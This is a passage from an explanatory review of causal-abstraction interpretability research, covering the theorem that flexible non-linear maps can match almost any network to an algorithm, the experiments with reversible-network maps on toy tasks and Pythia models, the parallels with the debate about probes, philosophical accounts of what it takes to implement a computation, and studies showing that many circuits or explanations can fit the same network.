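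The second premise can fail, for instance when a layer replaces many different negative numbers with zero. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely lose no information, again assuming exact real numbers. For small networks trained on the equality task, they compared the activations of 1.28 million random inputs and found no two alike, though some were very close. In the third layer, the smallest distance between the activations of inputs that agreed on both equalities was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed on at least one. A map would have to make very fine distinctions to use the information that remained.

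The third premise may fail in a language model whose vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of its activation vectors, because the model may be unable to rank some tokens first. The paper cites research suggesting that this is rare in practice. The fourth premise limits what "any algorithm" means. For example, an algorithm with ten sequential steps does not fit into a network with three layers.

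The construction uses the fifth premise, which seems to require that a network can do the task, only for ordinary runs and for swaps of an input with itself. Suppose the two-neuron network computed "p or q" instead, which is wrong on two of the four inputs. We could still choose the right output for all 12 mixed pairs, and two of the four self-swaps would also be right. The IIA would be 14/16, or 87.5%, even though the network does the task no better than chance.

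### Experiments with more flexible maps

The theorem shows that such maps exist, not that anyone can find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest only assigns neurons to variables, and the second is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The third is a reversible network, which splits the activations into halves x₁ and x₂ and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂), y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁).

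The functions F and G can be arbitrarily complicated, because subtraction recovers x₂ and then x₁. Stacking more of these steps makes the map more flexible.

The first task was the equality task from the original DAS experiments, on which the new networks were more than 99% accurate. As before, the variables for the two equalities were much harder to find with orthogonal matrices in the third layer. With ten-step reversible networks, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only these more flexible maps would have had no reason to locate the variables in one layer rather than another.

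The most flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. The maps were tested on inputs they had not seen in training, so they had not merely memorized examples. A random network preserves information about the objects, and a flexible map can presumably compute from it whether they are equal. As the networks were trained, simpler maps began to score well too.

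As in the DAS experiments, the researchers could not match the network to the algorithm that stores the first object. No map they tried raised the IIA much above 50%, even on the training data. When they cut the training data from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, a reversible network fitted those examples with an IIA of over 99%. They conclude that, on the full data, the map guaranteed by the theorem was too complicated for their reversible networks to represent.

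The second task was to name the indirect object, as in the circuit for Mary and John. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second of the two people named, and it outputs the other name. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task. Reversible networks reached near-perfect IIA on all four sizes when the models had random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the trained 31M and 70M models, though less accurately.

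The 410M model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight steps had near-perfect IIA from the start, before the model could do the task. Maps with one or two steps became perfect only later in training. Orthogonal matrices came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the orthogonal matrices, unlike the flexible maps, were measuring something real, but they say that they cannot justify this formally. The orthogonal matrices sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have supplied part of the answer.

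In another experiment, the researchers trained chosen neurons to carry an algorithm's variables, so they knew which algorithm each network used. The task was to decide whether (a = b and c = d) or (c = d and e = f) is true. One algorithm computes each "and" separately and combines the results with "or". The other computes "a = b or e = f" and combines the result with c = d using "and". The table gives approximate IIAs in the second layer.

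| The network learned | Algorithm tested | Neurons or orthogonal matrix | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and"s, then "or" | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two "and"s, then "or" | The other | 0.75 | Almost 1.00 |
| One "or", then "and" | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One "or", then "and" | The other | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The test identified the right algorithm both times with simple maps, but could not distinguish the two algorithms with flexible ones. This is the clearest evidence that a more flexible map can make the test less informative. It does not show that simple maps are always better, because the training put the variables into neurons, where simple maps can be used to find them.

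### The dilemma and the dispute about probes

Linear maps can miss real structure, such as the onion representations in small recurrent networks. Unrestricted maps would find these representations, but also structure that is not there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

Researchers who use probes have faced the same trade-off. If a layer loses no information, its activations determine every property of the input, so a sufficiently powerful probe could read off any property, even in a random network, by doing the computation itself. Researchers have proposed several ways to evaluate probes, but none has ended the dispute. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on arbitrary labels. In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting accuracy together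 with the probe's complexity, and Voita and Titov proposed measuring how concisely the labels can be described using the probe.

Interventions were supposed to avoid this difficulty because they test whether a network uses the information it contains. The theorem shows that the difficulty remains, with the change of coordinates now playing the role of the probe. The remedies used for probes also apply to these maps. Training a map on a deliberately absurd algorithm, the control suggested for parasite features, corresponds to testing a probe on arbitrary labels. A researcher can also report how IIA changes as the map becomes more flexible. In the Pythia experiment, the full set of curves distinguishes the trained model from the random one, although the best score does not.

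### Does the match extend to new inputs?

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, so one safeguard is to test a map on inputs unlike those used to find it. In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences differed but could contain the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even the flexible maps failed on the 410M model with random weights. On the trained model, the flexible maps still reached perfect IIA, and orthogonal matrices did reasonably well.

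This is a strong reply to the claim that flexible maps find structure in any language model. It does not settle the matter for small networks, where maps for untrained networks worked on new random objects. It also does not help to choose between two algorithms for a network that has learned the task, since both passed on new inputs in the experiment with known algorithms. A test on new inputs is stricter when they differ more from the old ones.

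Another reply is to restrict the maps in advance. If later layers read information by taking weighted sums, they can easily use a variable that a linear map can isolate. This is a reason to prefer linear maps, but it does not prove that networks use only linear maps. The restriction also does not rule out the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues describe.

### What it takes to implement a computation

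Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks were very capable. An early view held that a physical system implements a program if one can map its states to the program's states so that the transitions match. On that view, a rock that passes through three temperatures as it warms implements a program that goes from state A to B and back to A, because one can map the first and third temperatures to A and the second to B. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used arguments of this kind to show that the view makes implementation trivial. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts that match the parts of the program and are causally related in the same way.

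Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this reply precise. They propose a principle of "no computation without abstraction", under which a system implements an algorithm only if, after some change of coordinates, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system. This rules out the rock, because its states don't show what would happen under intervention. But they acknowledge that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, because its maps respect causes and interventions.

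Their own example shows how strange an implementation can be. In the familiar algorithm for two pairs of objects, P and Q record whether the first and second pairs are equal, and the output is true if P and Q agree. Another circuit computes P and, separately, the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of it compares the second pair. Yet one can define Q as "P and the answer agree", which is true exactly when the second pair is equal. The change of coordinates from P and the answer to P and Q is invertible, and under it the circuit implements the algorithm. To set P to false without changing Q, one has to change both parts of the circuit, making P false and making the answer true exactly when the second pair is unequal.

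Requiring that the circuit really represent Q may not exclude such cases. The paper uses three conditions for representation: the part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. On its account, the strange circuit meets all three if a representation can be an operation on the circuit instead of a state of one component.

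Geiger and colleagues therefore do not dispute the theorem. They suggest that it can be read as good news, since it describes how to use concepts people understand to control any network that solves a task. If the only aim is to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, they are inclined to accept that every such match is a genuine implementation. They add that the required interventions may be too complicated to carry out, and that Sutter and colleagues found them strikingly hard to learn. The interventions were hard to learn for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the flexible maps worked almost perfectly for the two algorithms that compare pairs.

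In their view, the choice of map matters when an explanation is meant to predict behavior on new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the familiar algorithm, we expect the child to be able to compare a pair of arrows too. That expectation holds only if the child's way of representing "same" extends to arrows without a new translation, and a contrived map gives no reason to think it does. As evidence that simple maps do better, they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to find variables that helped predict whether a language model would answer unfamiliar versions of a task correctly.

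The main strength of this account is that it turns a philosophical question into one that experiments can address. It also makes the answer depend on what we want to predict, so a network may implement an algorithm for one purpose but not for another. The account does not always favor linear maps, since the non-linear map had the higher IIA with new names in the trained Pythia model.

### When several explanations fit equally well

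Even an agreed restriction on the map would not guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, using only neurons and groups of neurons, with no change of coordinates. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1.

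They started with two algorithms made of logic gates and tried every assignment of neurons to the intermediate variables. Leaving out redundant versions, they found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They also started from the network and found 85 circuits that compute XOR on their own. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, with a threshold that divides its activations into 0 and 1. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent labelings on average, or 45,543 in total.

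These totals overstate how many different explanations there are. For one circuit in a similar network, the paper lists all 24 labelings. One neuron's activation is lowest when both bits are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. Its label is "not both" with a low threshold and "neither" with a high one. Any two-valued label merges at least two of these three levels, and a single three-valued variable would replace both labels. Two other labelings differ only in whether a later neuron computes "not both" or "not both, or neither", which are the same function because "neither" implies "not both". Some of the 159 assignments may also be compatible, since a variable that one layer computes and the next layer copies has two correct locations.

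Even so, a perfect score did not identify a unique algorithm or location, and the number of alternatives grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though going beyond four gates made no noticeable further difference. This is consistent with the idea that having more tasks to perform leaves a network less room for alternative explanations.

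Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about wide layers. The researchers leave open whether the problem is as severe in large language models, which differ from all these networks in size, design and training.

Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on the purpose. Two explanations that both let a researcher predict and control the network may be equally useful, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. If the aim is to know which mechanism the network uses, Méloux and colleagues think stricter tests are necessary. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one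 candidate. They suggest combining several independent criteria and using causal abstraction more fully, which would require accounting for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation shows that two models agree under intervention, but does not show where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a given network can be mapped to a given algorithm in more than one way.

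*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an exhaustive test on three families of trained language models, which tries every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Non-uniqueness therefore occurs beyond toy networks, but its extent varies from case to case and can be measured. The test covers only subsets of one group, so it could miss alternatives elsewhere in the model.

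The choice between alternative circuits would be fairly harmless if they all carried out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study that found this for circuits with different structures, but its own circuits, which came from different but defensible choices of analysis, were not functionally interchangeable. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, argues that researchers should state the assumptions under which their explanation would be the right one. Examples include the assumption in activation patching that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the assumption in causal abstraction that the correspondence between network and algorithm holds under intervention.
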